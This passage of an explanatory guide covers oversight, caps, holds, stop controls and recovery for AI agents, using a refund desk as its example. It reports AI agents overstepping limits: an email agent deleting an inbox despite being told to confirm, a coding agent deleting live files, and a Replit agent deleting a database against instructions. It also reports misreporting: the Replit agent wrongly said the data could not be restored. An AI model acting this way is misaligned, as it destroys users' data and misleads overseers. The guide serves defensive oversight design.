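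An automated reviewer needs written limits on what the agent may do. "Deal with this complaint" leaves the reviewer to guess those limits, while "Refund this order only, to the original card, up to the order total, and do not change the subscription" gives it specific terms to check an action against. The reviewer also needs the records that show whether the action fits those terms. In a common test across nine models, with the limits already stated, adding the results of earlier tool calls reduced misses from 9% to 2%.

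Stated limits also have to be binding. In one run with Codex, the reviewer rated some actions as poorly authorised but approved them anyway, usually noting that the effect was small or reversible. A reviewer should not approve an action that the desk's policy rules out, even if it rates the risk as low.

### Sending some cases to people, and not all

Sending reviewers more cases can make the approval step less reliable if they become less careful as requests pile up. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this with a simulation of 125 actions by a coding agent, 83 of which needed approval or should never have run. In the simulation, a guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer.

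The simulated reviewer is perfect up to a certain capacity, *C*. After that, reliability falls by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20%:

*reliability* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *requests so far* − *C*))

With a high threshold, the guard lets dangerous actions through unseen. With a low one, the reviewer is exhausted by the time many of them arrive. The best setting is in between:

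| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Dangerous actions that get through | If the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed this fatigue curve and did not fit it to real people, so the simulation shows that escalating everything can be worse, but not that it is worse in any particular workplace. The best shares are also high because two-thirds of the actions were dangerous and the guard was poor at telling them from safe ones. At the refund desk, by contrast, 2% of decisions are wrong.

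The same curve gives a rough estimate of how much money the $200 limit saves. Suppose the 80 large refunds average $300. The other 920 then average about $39, and the day's 20 errors still cost $1,200 in total. At a 2% error rate, 1.6 of the large refunds are wrong, worth $480 in total, and a clerk who carefully reads all 80 stops them.

If the desk sent all 1,000 refunds to staff with a capacity of 150, they would catch about a third of the errors, worth roughly $400. If their reliability could fall to 5%, the lowest rate in Anthropic's experiment, they would save only about $260. The limit therefore saves more money with far less reading, but it catches fewer errors, 1.6 compared with nearly seven of the 20. The gate works better on selected cases only because the limit selects the most expensive mistakes. If every error were equally harmful, the desk would need to select cases by another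 sign of trouble, such as a new account or a rule that changed last week.

All of this assumes a fresh clerk catches every error. If the desk's clerks caught only 13.6% of errors, as the testers did, the gate would stop about one wrong large refund in a five-day week. The desk can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors among the requests (see "Testing the controls and changing them over time").

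## Slowing automated steps down

The approval gate covers the refund desk's 80 largest refunds each day, but the other 920 go out without a person's approval. Slow-down controls reduce the number of wrong payments made before someone stops the work, but they don't make the refund decisions more accurate.

If a fault makes every action wrong, the exposure is:

*exposure* = *actions per hour* × (*hours until staff notice and halt the work* − *hours each action waits before taking effect*)

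If the wait is longer than the time it takes to notice the fault, the exposure is zero. If the fault affects only some actions, the result is multiplied by their share.

Suppose an update makes every refund wrong and staff notice after three hours. For simplicity, assume there is no approval gate and the desk normally pays each refund at once instead of in an evening batch. The desk usually handles 100 requests an hour, but after an outage it might replay a backlog at 2,000 an hour.

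| Controls | Wrong refunds paid | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 × 3 = 6,000 | $360,000 |
| Two-hour hold | 2,000 × (3 − 2) = 2,000 | $120,000 |
| Cap of 120 an hour | 120 × 3 = 360 | $21,600 |
| Cap and hold | 120 × (3 − 2) = 120 | $7,200 |

At the desk's usual pace, 300 wrong refunds ($18,000) would go out in three hours with or without the cap. The hold would still reduce that to 100 ($6,000).

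### Limits on rate and spending

A cap on payments per hour belongs at the payment tool or, better still, in the payment system, which is the last point before the money leaves. If each agent had its own cap of 120 payments an hour, ten copies of the agent could together make 1,200. A replay script might also send payments without going through an agent.

A cap on the number of payments does not limit their size. If a fault turned $60 refunds into $190 refunds, just below the $200 gate, 120 refunds an hour would cost $22,800. The desk therefore also needs a spending cap. A cap of $7,200 an hour, enough for 120 refunds at the usual $60, would stop the faulty refunds after 37.

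When the desk reaches a cap, the tool should alert the staff and queue the extra payments rather than refuse them, because a model that receives a refusal may try another route. At 2,000 refunds an hour, the alert would come in under four minutes, long before the three hours in the example. But it would only show that volume was high, so staff who knew about the replay might ignore it. They should open a few cases whenever it goes off.

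### Holding the payment and the email

Suppose the faulty update takes effect at nine and staff notice at noon. With both controls, the 120 refunds decided between nine and ten have already gone out and need repair (see "Recovering from errors"). Another 240 are still waiting, and staff can cancel them as long as the stop also freezes the queue (see "Stopping a run safely").

The customer email also has to wait until the hold ends. Otherwise, the desk would have to write to 240 customers to take back a promised refund. An acknowledgement that promises nothing can go out immediately.

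A hold helps only if people can notice the error before the hold ends. Bank records and customers' replies reveal errors only after payment. If the desk relies on them, a two-hour hold also delays discovery by two hours, and the exposure stays the same. The desk should therefore draw its samples and alerts from payments still in the queue. It should also count the hold in staffed hours, since nobody is at work to cancel a payment due for release at three in the morning.

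The evening batch also acts as a hold of varying length. A refund decided at nine in the morning waits all day, while one decided just before the batch runs barely waits. The desk can fix this by including only payments at least two hours old.

### Small batches and staged release

The desk could also replay its backlog in batches of 100 and check a few cases from each batch before starting the next. A fault then affects at most one batch, however fast the software runs, provided the check catches it.

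Staged release does the same for a change to the workflow. The new version of the model, instructions or rules handles a small share of cases while the old version handles the rest, and its share grows if the results are good. If the faulty update had handled only 5% of the replay, it would have paid 300 wrong refunds in three hours ($18,000), even without a cap.

The security company CrowdStrike adopted staged release for its detection updates after an expensive failure. Its software runs on customers' computers and receives frequent updates to detect new attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released an update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 that crashed Windows machines, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%* (Doan and Day, 2024) cites a Microsoft figure of 8.5 million affected devices, an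 average of about 109,000 a minute. Withdrawing the update protected machines that had not yet received it but did not repair the ones that had crashed.

At the time, CrowdStrike released new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters. But it sent detection updates, which it had designed to respond quickly to new threats, to everyone at once.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the new procedure. An update first goes through a canary test, a trial on a small group of machines, and then moves through successively larger groups, called rings. After each move, CrowdStrike waits while it collects data from the machines, and rolls the update back if it finds a problem. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical infrastructure,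 but does not report how many faulty updates the rings have caught.

Staged updates can still be frequent. IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024) reports that CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day after it tightened its reviews.

Wrong refunds are harder to spot than crashed computers. If the refund desk only waited for trouble during the first stage, it would probably see none even if some refunds were wrong, so somebody has to read the early cases.

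### How much a clean start proves

If reviewers examine *n* random cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the daily-sample calculation in reverse. The limit is about 10% after 30 error-free cases and about 2% after 150.

The rule applies only when there are no errors. If the desk required 150 cases with no errors before expanding a release, it would reject about 95% of updates that matched the old version's 2% error rate.

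A more realistic aim is to rule out a high error rate. A 5% share gives the new version 50 cases a day, and staff can read them all as part of the 70 they normally sample. If they find no errors, the error rate is probably below 6%, and if they find one, that limit rises to about 9%. If reviewers recognise only half the errors they see, finding none in *n* cases supports an upper limit of 6/*n*, which is 12% for 50 cases.

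The rule also assumes that later cases resemble earlier ones. CrowdStrike says it trusted its July 2024 release partly because four earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble. Updates of this type could refer to 21 values, but the software on customers' machines supplied only 20. The earlier updates accepted anything for the 21st value, so the software never tried to read it. One of the July updates required a particular value there, and the machine crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

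Four clean releases are very weak evidence, since they only put the failure rate below about 53%. Even 400 would have shown nothing about a field that none of them used. Similarly, a refund agent's record on domestic orders is weak evidence of how it will handle orders in foreign currencies, so the desk should add some cases of each rare type to its random sample.

### Waiting before using a new AI model

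An organisation can also keep a new version away from its most sensitive work for a fixed time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposes this for AI development itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He is concerned that each new model could immediately speed up work on its successor.

Anthropic has pledged that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes this pledge, which Amodei calls an experiment, and his proposal for an initial industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait, and links the shorter period to investor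 pressure and competition.

Research continues with the previous model during the wait, which makes the delay less disruptive but also less effective. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used an existing forecasting model to estimate the effect of both waiting periods. A 14-day wait postponed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, though these results depend on the forecasting model's assumptions. Häggström, who thinks Anthropic should stop altogether, makes a rougher estimate of 84 days, based on six generations of models with a 14-day wait for each.

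These figures measure only how much a wait slows development. A wait could also give people time to examine a new model before they rely on it, which is the main reason a refund desk would want one. Anthropic announced its trial on 30 November 2026, so it is too early to judge the results.

### Narrowing permissions when errors rise

The harness can also reduce an agent's permissions when errors become more common. On the refund desk, it might halve the hourly cap or lower the amount the AI can pay without approval. A further reduction would let the AI draft refunds but not issue them. The harness should make these reductions automatically, but a person should decide when to restore the permissions, since errors may fall only because the agent is doing less.

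CrowdStrike says its software switches to a safe mode when it detects that a machine is crashing repeatedly. Claude Code similarly returns decisions to a person after three blocked calls in a row.

The trigger has to allow for chance. Suppose the desk narrows permissions whenever its daily sample of 70 contains at least five errors. At the usual 2% error rate, this would happen on about one day in 75. The rule would trigger on about 84% of days if the error rate rose to 10%, but on only about 15% of days if it doubled to 4%. It would therefore catch a serious fault quickly but could miss a small one for a week or more. Failed payments and clerks' refusals would give faster signals, though they would miss incorrect refunds that look normal.

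Narrowing can't rely on sending every case to staff, who can examine only 150 a day. Lowering the cap from 120 to 60 refunds an hour would halve the exposure in the replay example, but the queue would grow by 40 cases an hour.

### Slowing the reviewer

All of these controls slow the machine, which gives people more time but doesn't make them pay attention. Another approach is to slow the reviewer with what researchers call *cognitive forcing functions*, which are designs that interrupt a quick decision and make people think, such as a medical checklist.

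Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an experiment with 199 people before today's agents existed. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement. A simulated AI made suggestions, and it identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, while others used one of three forcing designs:

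- They had to click a button to see the suggestion.
- They had to give their own answer first.
- They had to wait 30 seconds while a message said that the AI was processing the image.

When the AI named the wrong ingredient, the results were:

| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | 64% | 48% | Not applicable |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

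Forcing helped, but people still did much better on these questions without AI. Across all questions, the forcing designs barely changed how often people chose the right ingredient (57%, compared with 56%), so participants probably rejected a few more good suggestions too. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether a simple wait works as well as asking for an answer first. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex.

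A later experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), tested questions about an AI's plan with 214 people doing AI-assisted writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some had to do both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding mental effort. Combining the two questions seemed no better and possibly worse. Users thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their preferences were a poor guide to which design worked best.

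Forcing designs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three of them failed to reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations. The experiment had 373 participants and concerned the risk of violence by psychiatric patients.

On the refund desk, a 30-second wait before each of the 80 daily approvals would take 40 minutes of staff time, and clerks could spend the wait looking at something else. Asking them about an unchecked assumption, such as "Does the photo show the item on this order?", would probably be better. The desk would still have to measure whether the question helped clerks catch more errors.

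### What delay costs

Slow-down controls also delay correct work. On an ordinary day, a two-hour hold delays about 980 correct decisions to give staff a chance to stop 20 wrong ones. Some customers will write again if they hear nothing, which adds to the workload and creates a risk of paying twice. In security work, a delay can leave customers without protection against a new attack.

A cap makes a backlog take longer to clear. With 100 new requests an hour and a cap of 120, the desk can clear only 20 old cases an hour, so a backlog of 6,000 would take 300 working hours, or 30 working days. Running at the cap day and night would clear it in just over three days. But a fault that began as staff left for the night would run for 14 hours before they returned. Even with a two-hour hold, 1,440 wrong refunds ($86,400) would go out in that time.

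Raising the cap for a limited time is a safer way to clear a month-long backlog than switching it off. Staff will be tempted to switch it off, much as many Claude Code users wrote broad rules to avoid approval requests. After checking the first few batches, a manager could set the cap to 300 refunds an hour for three working days, which is enough to clear the 6,000 cases. If every refund then went wrong and staff noticed after three hours, the two-hour hold would limit the loss to 300 refunds, or $18,000. The manager can decide before the replay starts whether that loss is acceptable, and the software should restore the old cap automatically after the three days.

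## Stopping a run safely

Caps and holds give staff time to stop a fault, but staff have to stop everything that can still act. In the replay example, staff notice the faulty update at noon, after three hours. The AI has decided 6,000 refunds by then. The desk has paid 120, another 240 are in the two-hour hold, and 5,640 are waiting behind the hourly cap. If staff stop the AI but not the queue, the payment tool will keep releasing 120 refunds an hour for 49 hours, and the desk will lose another $352,800.

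### Four kinds of stop

Stopping can mean pausing a run, cancelling it, revoking its credentials or shutting down the whole service:

| Stop | What it does | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The harness makes no new tool calls but keeps the state of the run, so work can resume | A command already in progress; helper agents; queued payments and emails |
| Cancel the run | The harness ends the run for good | Helper agents that run separately; other runs; the queue |
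| Revoke credentials | The payment system rejects the agent's requests | The agent, which may try another route; payments already accepted; any other keys it holds |
| Shut down the service | Every program in the workflow ends | Jobs at outside companies, such as the bank; programs that restart automatically |

None of these undoes an action that has already gone out. To stop the remaining actions, the refund desk has to halt the agent and its helpers, freeze the payment queue and the outbox, and block the payment key. Staff should be able to do all of this with one control, because they may forget a step in an emergency.

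Trading firms face the same problem with orders that their software has already sent to several exchanges. *Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, explains that a firm may use several systems and procedures, but a single decision must be enough to withdraw all its orders, or any subset, immediately. To withdraw a subset, the firm has to know where each order came from. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) therefore requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind every order. If the refund desk labels each queued payment with the version of the agent that decided it, staff can cancel the faulty update's 5,880 refunds and let older ones through.

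### Why a message is not enough

Typing "stop" to an agent does not reliably stop it. The model receives the message only when the harness includes it in the next prompt, and even then the model may not follow it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta Superintelligence, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In her posts, which PC Gamer's *I had to RUN to my Mac mini* (2026) reproduces, she describes watching the agent "speedrun" deleting her inbox. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on.

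According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), Yue said the agent lost her instruction when its software condensed the earlier conversation. The database describes the deletion as attempted, but Yue wrote as if it was happening in front of her. The evidence is her own posts and screenshots, so the extent of the damage is uncertain.

One person replied to Yue that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, though she would have needed to repeat it if several tasks were queued. PC Gamer's writer noticed that Yue first wrote "do not do that" and then variations on "stop", but never the word alone. If the reply is right, OpenClaw had a working stop command, but users had to know the exact word and send it once per task. A panicking user needs a button that works from a phone and stops every task.

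That button should set a stop signal outside the model. The harness checks the signal before each tool call and refuses the call if someone has set it, whatever the model outputs. The payment queue checks the same signal before each release. If the harness fails, staff can still revoke the key at the payment system.

### Automatic triggers

Some damage happens too fast for a person to stop. On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim, from a Reddit post that no longer exists, that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 working files in 103 seconds. At that rate, about 470 files a second, someone who took 30 seconds to notice and press a stop button would have lost about 14,000 files. This developer had even less chance to react, because the agent reported the damage only afterwards, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»*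 (2026).

The developer had asked the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. But the test environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and followed them into the live files, according to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*. InternetUA reports that it deleted about 55,550 files, including about 7,300 that it was supposed to delete.

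An automatic trigger halts a run when a measurement crosses a limit. A limit of 8,000 deletions would have halted this run after about 15 seconds, but by then it might have deleted as many as 8,000 live files. Halting at the first deletion outside the test environment would have been better. To do that, the software would have to check each file's real location, because a path through a junction appears to lead to a file inside the test environment.

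The trigger must also be able to interrupt a command in progress. If one command did all the deleting, a harness that checked only between tool calls would have acted too late. No trigger of this kind can help when a single request does all the damage, as in the nine-second PocketOS deletion.

The refund desk could use these triggers:

| Trigger | Illustrative setting | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
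| Error rate | Clerks refuse three refunds in a block of 20 | Errors that clerks don't recognise |
| Spending | Payments reach the $7,200 hourly cap within 20 minutes | A steady trickle of wrong refunds |
| Unusual deletions | The agent tries to delete any order or ledger record | Records that it overwrites with wrong values |
| Repeated refusals | The harness refuses three calls in a row on one case | An agent that finds a permitted route to the same result |

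The deletion limit is zero because the desk never needs to delete a record. If 2% of large refunds are wrong and clerks catch every error, the error-rate trigger will go off by chance in about 0.7% of blocks. With 80 large refunds a day, that is about one false alarm every 35 working days.

If an update made every refund wrong, the third refusal would come after about 22 minutes at the desk's normal pace. By then the AI would have decided roughly 38 refunds, all still in the two-hour hold. If the trigger also froze the queue, no wrong refund would go out.

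A false alarm that stops the desk for half an hour delays about 50 cases, while a fault that makes every refund wrong costs $6,000 an hour. The desk can therefore use fairly sensitive triggers. A hospital or a power station, where stopping can itself cause harm, would need to set them more carefully.

### Stuck or exploring?

A stuck agent wastes money and may try risky workarounds, but from outside it can look much like one that is making progress. A coding agent that runs the same test 12 times might be repeating a failed fix, or it might be ruling out one cause after another. An agent that checks the same payment's status every minute might just be waiting for a slow bank.

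The clearest sign that an agent is stuck is that it repeats a call with the same arguments and gets the same result, when nothing else has changed in between. But a stuck agent can also vary its calls slightly without learning anything, and a check for exact repeats would miss it. Limits on time or spending stop both kinds of stuck agent, but they also stop agents working on difficult tasks.

Hassan and colleagues propose that agents facing a difficult trade-off or an ambiguous task send people a structured request for help. This would help only if the agent recognises the trade-off or ambiguity.

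Since the software can't reliably distinguish the two, it should pause the run rather than cancel it. If the pause was a mistake, a person can resume the run with only a few minutes lost. The person needs to see what the agent has tried, what happened each time and when it last made progress. Hassan and colleagues warn that greater automation often replaces failures of execution with failures of supervision, including fragile handoffs. A prompt showing only "Continue?" would be a fragile handoff.

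The harness can also restrict what the agent may do before it pauses. After three failed attempts, for example, it could let the agent read and search but not change anything. The agent could then keep investigating, but it couldn't use a newly found key to delete something.

### What counts as a safe state

A workflow is in a safe state if nothing is still acting, no set of connected changes is half finished, and the workflow can stay that way without further harm until people decide what to do. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an independent guide to the EU law, notes that reaching a safe state is a different engineering problem from stopping execution.

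Suppose someone stops an agent after it has converted 40,000 of 100,000 customer records to a new format. The old program can't read the converted records, and the new program can't read the rest. A small conversion can run as a single database transaction, which the database either completes or discards. A larger one can run in batches, with a program that reads both formats, so that staff can stop it safely after any batch.

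The refund desk has a similar weak point between sending a payment and recording it in the ledger. If the run stops after the bank has paid $60 but before the agent has recorded it, the order still shows no refund, and a clerk who picks up the case might pay the customer again. The stop should let the ledger update finish, or else mark the case "Payment sent, not recorded".

Revoking every credential at once could cause this problem, because the agent would lose access to the ledger along with the payment system. The desk should block the payment key first and leave the ledger key working until the open cases are complete. If staff no longer trust the agent with the ledger, ordinary software or a clerk can make the remaining entries.

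The desk therefore needs two settings. An orderly stop starts nothing new and gives connected steps up to a minute to finish. An immediate stop cuts everything off and leaves staff to sort out the unfinished cases. The immediate stop is right when the step in progress is doing the damage. At the speed reported in September, the developer would have lost another 28,000 files in one more minute.

A 2017 European Commission regulation on trading requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, and to have another way to manage the algorithm's outstanding orders and positions. If an algorithm stops after buying shares that it was about to sell, the firm still owns them and can still lose money.

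### Who may stop the run and who may restart it

Any clerk on duty at the refund desk should be able to stop payments without asking permission, and nobody should criticise a clerk for a false alarm. *EU AI Act human oversight* warns that if people need a second team's help to override a system, in practice they won't override it. If a full shutdown would affect other departments, the desk can ask clerks to call a supervisor first, but a clerk who gets no answer within a few minutes should be able to go ahead with the shutdown.

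Someone outside the team should also be able to stop the run. The EU's trading rules require real-time monitoring by both the trader in charge of the algorithm and an independent risk-control function that does not report to that trader. At the refund desk, this second monitor could be someone in accounts whose targets don't depend on how many refunds go out. The EU rules also require firms to test their contact procedures, so that staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency outside trading hours.

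An outside company can stop a run as a last resort. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member's orders if the member asks and is technically unable to do so itself, or if the order book contains erroneous duplicates. The refund desk could similarly arrange for its bank to block outgoing refunds after a phone call, even if the desk's own systems have failed.

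Restarting should be harder than stopping. EU trading firms must limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When an algorithm reaches the limit, the system disables itself until a designated staff member turns it back on. On the refund desk, a named manager should restart the work only after staff have contained the fault and listed the unfinished cases. The first batch after the restart should be small enough for staff to check in full. The agent must not hold any credential that could clear the stop signal.

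### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million after its software sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, and the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the sequence:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers |
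| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and does not retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs new code on seven of eight servers and misses the last; nobody checks |
| 1 August, from 8:01 | An internal system sends staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled" before the market opens; nobody acts on them |
| 9:30 | The market opens, and the eighth server starts sending orders without counting the shares already traded |
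| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which then start running Power Peg too |

The software turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold $3.15 billion of shares in 74 other companies and would have to buy those shares back. Stopping the software kept these positions from growing, but Knight still had to close them, which produced the loss.

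Senior employees at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. That account had a $2 million limit, which Knight would have passed within about a second at the morning's average pace, but the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent the orders. The monitoring tool relied on people to watch it, gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it already had them for some strategies in one trading group.

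The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading, and one attempted repair made the problem worse. Disconnecting the order router would have stopped the problem from growing, whatever the cause, but the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. That guidance could be a single line, such as "If orders going out exceed orders coming in, disconnect first and investigate afterwards."

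Knight had also installed the new code over several days, a few servers at a time. The gradual rollout did not expose the missed server, because the trading programme that used the new code did not begin until 1 August. The 97 emails were the best warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not generally read them.

An earlier incident had given Knight a chance to add a general stop. In October 2011, one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not ask whether other systems could send wrong orders. It later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case over the 2012 incident, the first enforcement action under the US market access rule (SEC, 2013).

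### What the law requires

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to enable human overseers to interrupt a system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". The duty applies "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 does not define a safe state, so providers have to work out what it means for each system.

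The rule does not apply yet. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), amendments that postponed the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets two new dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for remote biometric identification.
- **2 August 2028** for high-risk AI in products that certain other EU laws already regulate.

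Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The rules for algorithmic trading are more specific. EU regulation requires a firm to have "kill functionality", meaning it can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders. The firm must also block orders before they go out if they exceed limits on price, value or volume, and cap the number of messages its systems send. Alerts must reach staff within five seconds. That would have been long enough to lose about 2,300 files in the September incident, so the blocks that need no human response matter more than the alerts.

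The US rule, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (Federal Register, 2010), concentrates on preventing bad orders. Brokers need controls that block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits and orders that appear to be erroneous. According to the rule text on GovInfo, the broker must have "direct and exclusive" control of them. The SEC also treated Knight's lack of guidance on disconnecting as a violation, so a broker needs a procedure for stopping as well as limits.

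None of these trading rules applies to a refund desk, but the desk could make the same mistakes as the firms they cover. FINRA oversees US brokers, and its *Market Access Rule* lists common failings. Some firms set unreasonable limits, while others raise limits during the day without approval or don't make sure that temporary increases expire. Some rely on several separate controls without considering the total.

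## Recovering from errors

After staff stop the refund desk, they still have to repair what it has already done. They may have to repair three things separately, because restoring one does not restore the others: the agent's own state, such as its notes and its place in the task; the files and records it changed; and the outside world, including customers' bank accounts and the emails customers have read.

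A checkpoint often saves only the agent's own state. *Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (Pearson, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that answers questions about company policy, such as whether a manager can dismiss someone immediately for expense fraud. If the risk is high, the run pauses for a reviewer, and a checkpoint saves the draft answer, the risk level and the relevant policy passages, which the run needs to finish after the pause. But if the assistant had already emailed the employee, returning to an earlier checkpoint would remove the email from the agent's record but not from the employee's inbox.

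### Five ways to undo an error

These are the main recovery mechanisms, starting with the one that removes an error most completely:

| Mechanism | How the refund desk could use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staging: changes wait until a person commits them | Payments and emails stay in a queue | Correct work waits too, and somebody has to review it |
| Snapshot: a saved copy of a whole system at one moment | A copy of the ledger before each batch | Restoring it erases later work |
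| Version history: successive versions of chosen files | Earlier versions of the refund rules | It covers only the files that somebody chose to track |
| Separate backup: a copy kept somewhere else | A nightly copy of the ledger with another provider | It is usually older and slower to restore |
| Compensating action | A correcting entry or a repayment request | The original action still happened |

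A weaker recovery mechanism can survive events that destroy a stronger one. A snapshot on the same disk as the ledger is convenient, but it is lost if the disk fails or an agent deletes the whole volume. PocketOS lost access to its backups when an agent deleted the volume. The desk therefore needs a separate backup, even if it rarely uses it, and the agent should hold no credential that can delete that backup.

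### Sagas

*Sagas*, a 1987 paper by Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem, sets out a way to organise compensating actions for database transactions that take so long that locking the data throughout would delay other transactions. A saga splits the transaction into steps, *T₁* to *Tₙ*, which take effect one at a time. Each step that might need undoing has a compensating step, *C₁*, *C₂* and so on.

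If every step succeeds, the system runs *T₁*, *T₂*, … *Tₙ*. If it has to stop after step *j*, it runs the compensating steps in reverse order, from *Cⱼ* back to *C₁*.

On the refund desk, *T₁* could queue a payment, *T₂* write the ledger entry and *T₃* email the customer. *C₁* would cancel the payment and *C₂* add a correcting entry. If the email address was invalid, the software could correct the ledger and then cancel the payment, or hold both while a clerk found the right address. The email comes last because it has no good compensating step.

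Other programs can see a saga's intermediate results. One can read the ledger entry before the saga reverses it, and might refuse a second refund because of that entry. A compensating step can also fail, for instance if the bank has already collected the payment. When a step fails this way, a person has to take over.

An agent may take its actions in a different order on each run, so nobody can write the sequence for undoing them in advance. The harness can build that sequence during the run by recording a compensating action with each action.

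### How much loss and delay to accept

An organisation needs two recovery targets for each system. The *recovery point objective* is how much recent work the organisation is prepared to lose, measured in time. The *recovery time objective* is how long restoration may take.

If the desk makes one ledger entry per request, restoring from a nightly backup could lose a full day's 1,000 entries, and restoring from an hourly snapshot could lose 100. A continuous log of changes lets the database rebuild its state as of any chosen moment, so restoring from it might lose only the last few seconds of entries.

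Those figures apply when the newest copy is error-free. If staff take three hours to notice an error in the ledger, restoring the newest clean hourly snapshot could discard nearly four hours of work, or about 400 entries, most of them correct. Faster detection reduces the loss even if the backup schedule stays the same.

If the ledger takes four hours to restore, a backlog of 400 requests builds up, and the desk would need two working days to clear it under the usual cap. A manager who wants to clear it within one day has to shorten the restoration or plan to raise the cap temporarily.

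### When restoration fails

The Replit incident of July 2025 shows why people should know how to restore a system before they need to. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. According to his posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. It then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one anyway and recovered it.

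The recovery mechanism worked, but the agent described it incorrectly. An agent may not have reliable information about the backups of the system it runs on, so staff should follow a written restoration procedure. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate development databases from live ones, which would also keep an agent's experiments away from customers' data.

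Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to a Swedish television production's server had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge*, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* (15 October 2026). The backup system had failed, so nobody could recover the edit. The raw footage survived, and the producers had to cut the entire season again.

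The agent's role is disputed. TV4, the broadcaster that commissioned the programme, investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI. Either way, a working backup would have turned months of lost editing into a much shorter interruption. The raw footage is also an example of why original inputs are worth keeping. If the refund desk lost its ledger and every backup, it could slowly rebuild much of the ledger from customers' requests and bank records.

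### The 290 reports of file damage

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* is the most useful source for a broader view of how recovery goes. Zhong, Liao and colleagues gathered 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, about 13 agent products. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of software vulnerabilities. The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

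They labelled 100 reports by hand to define their categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its output and refined the definitions. In 158 reports, harm had definitely occurred. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing any damage. The figures on consequences come from the 207 incidents and attacks, leaving out cases where the relevant fact was unknown:

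| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Could the user recover? | 31% easily; 29% with substantial effort; 40% not fully |
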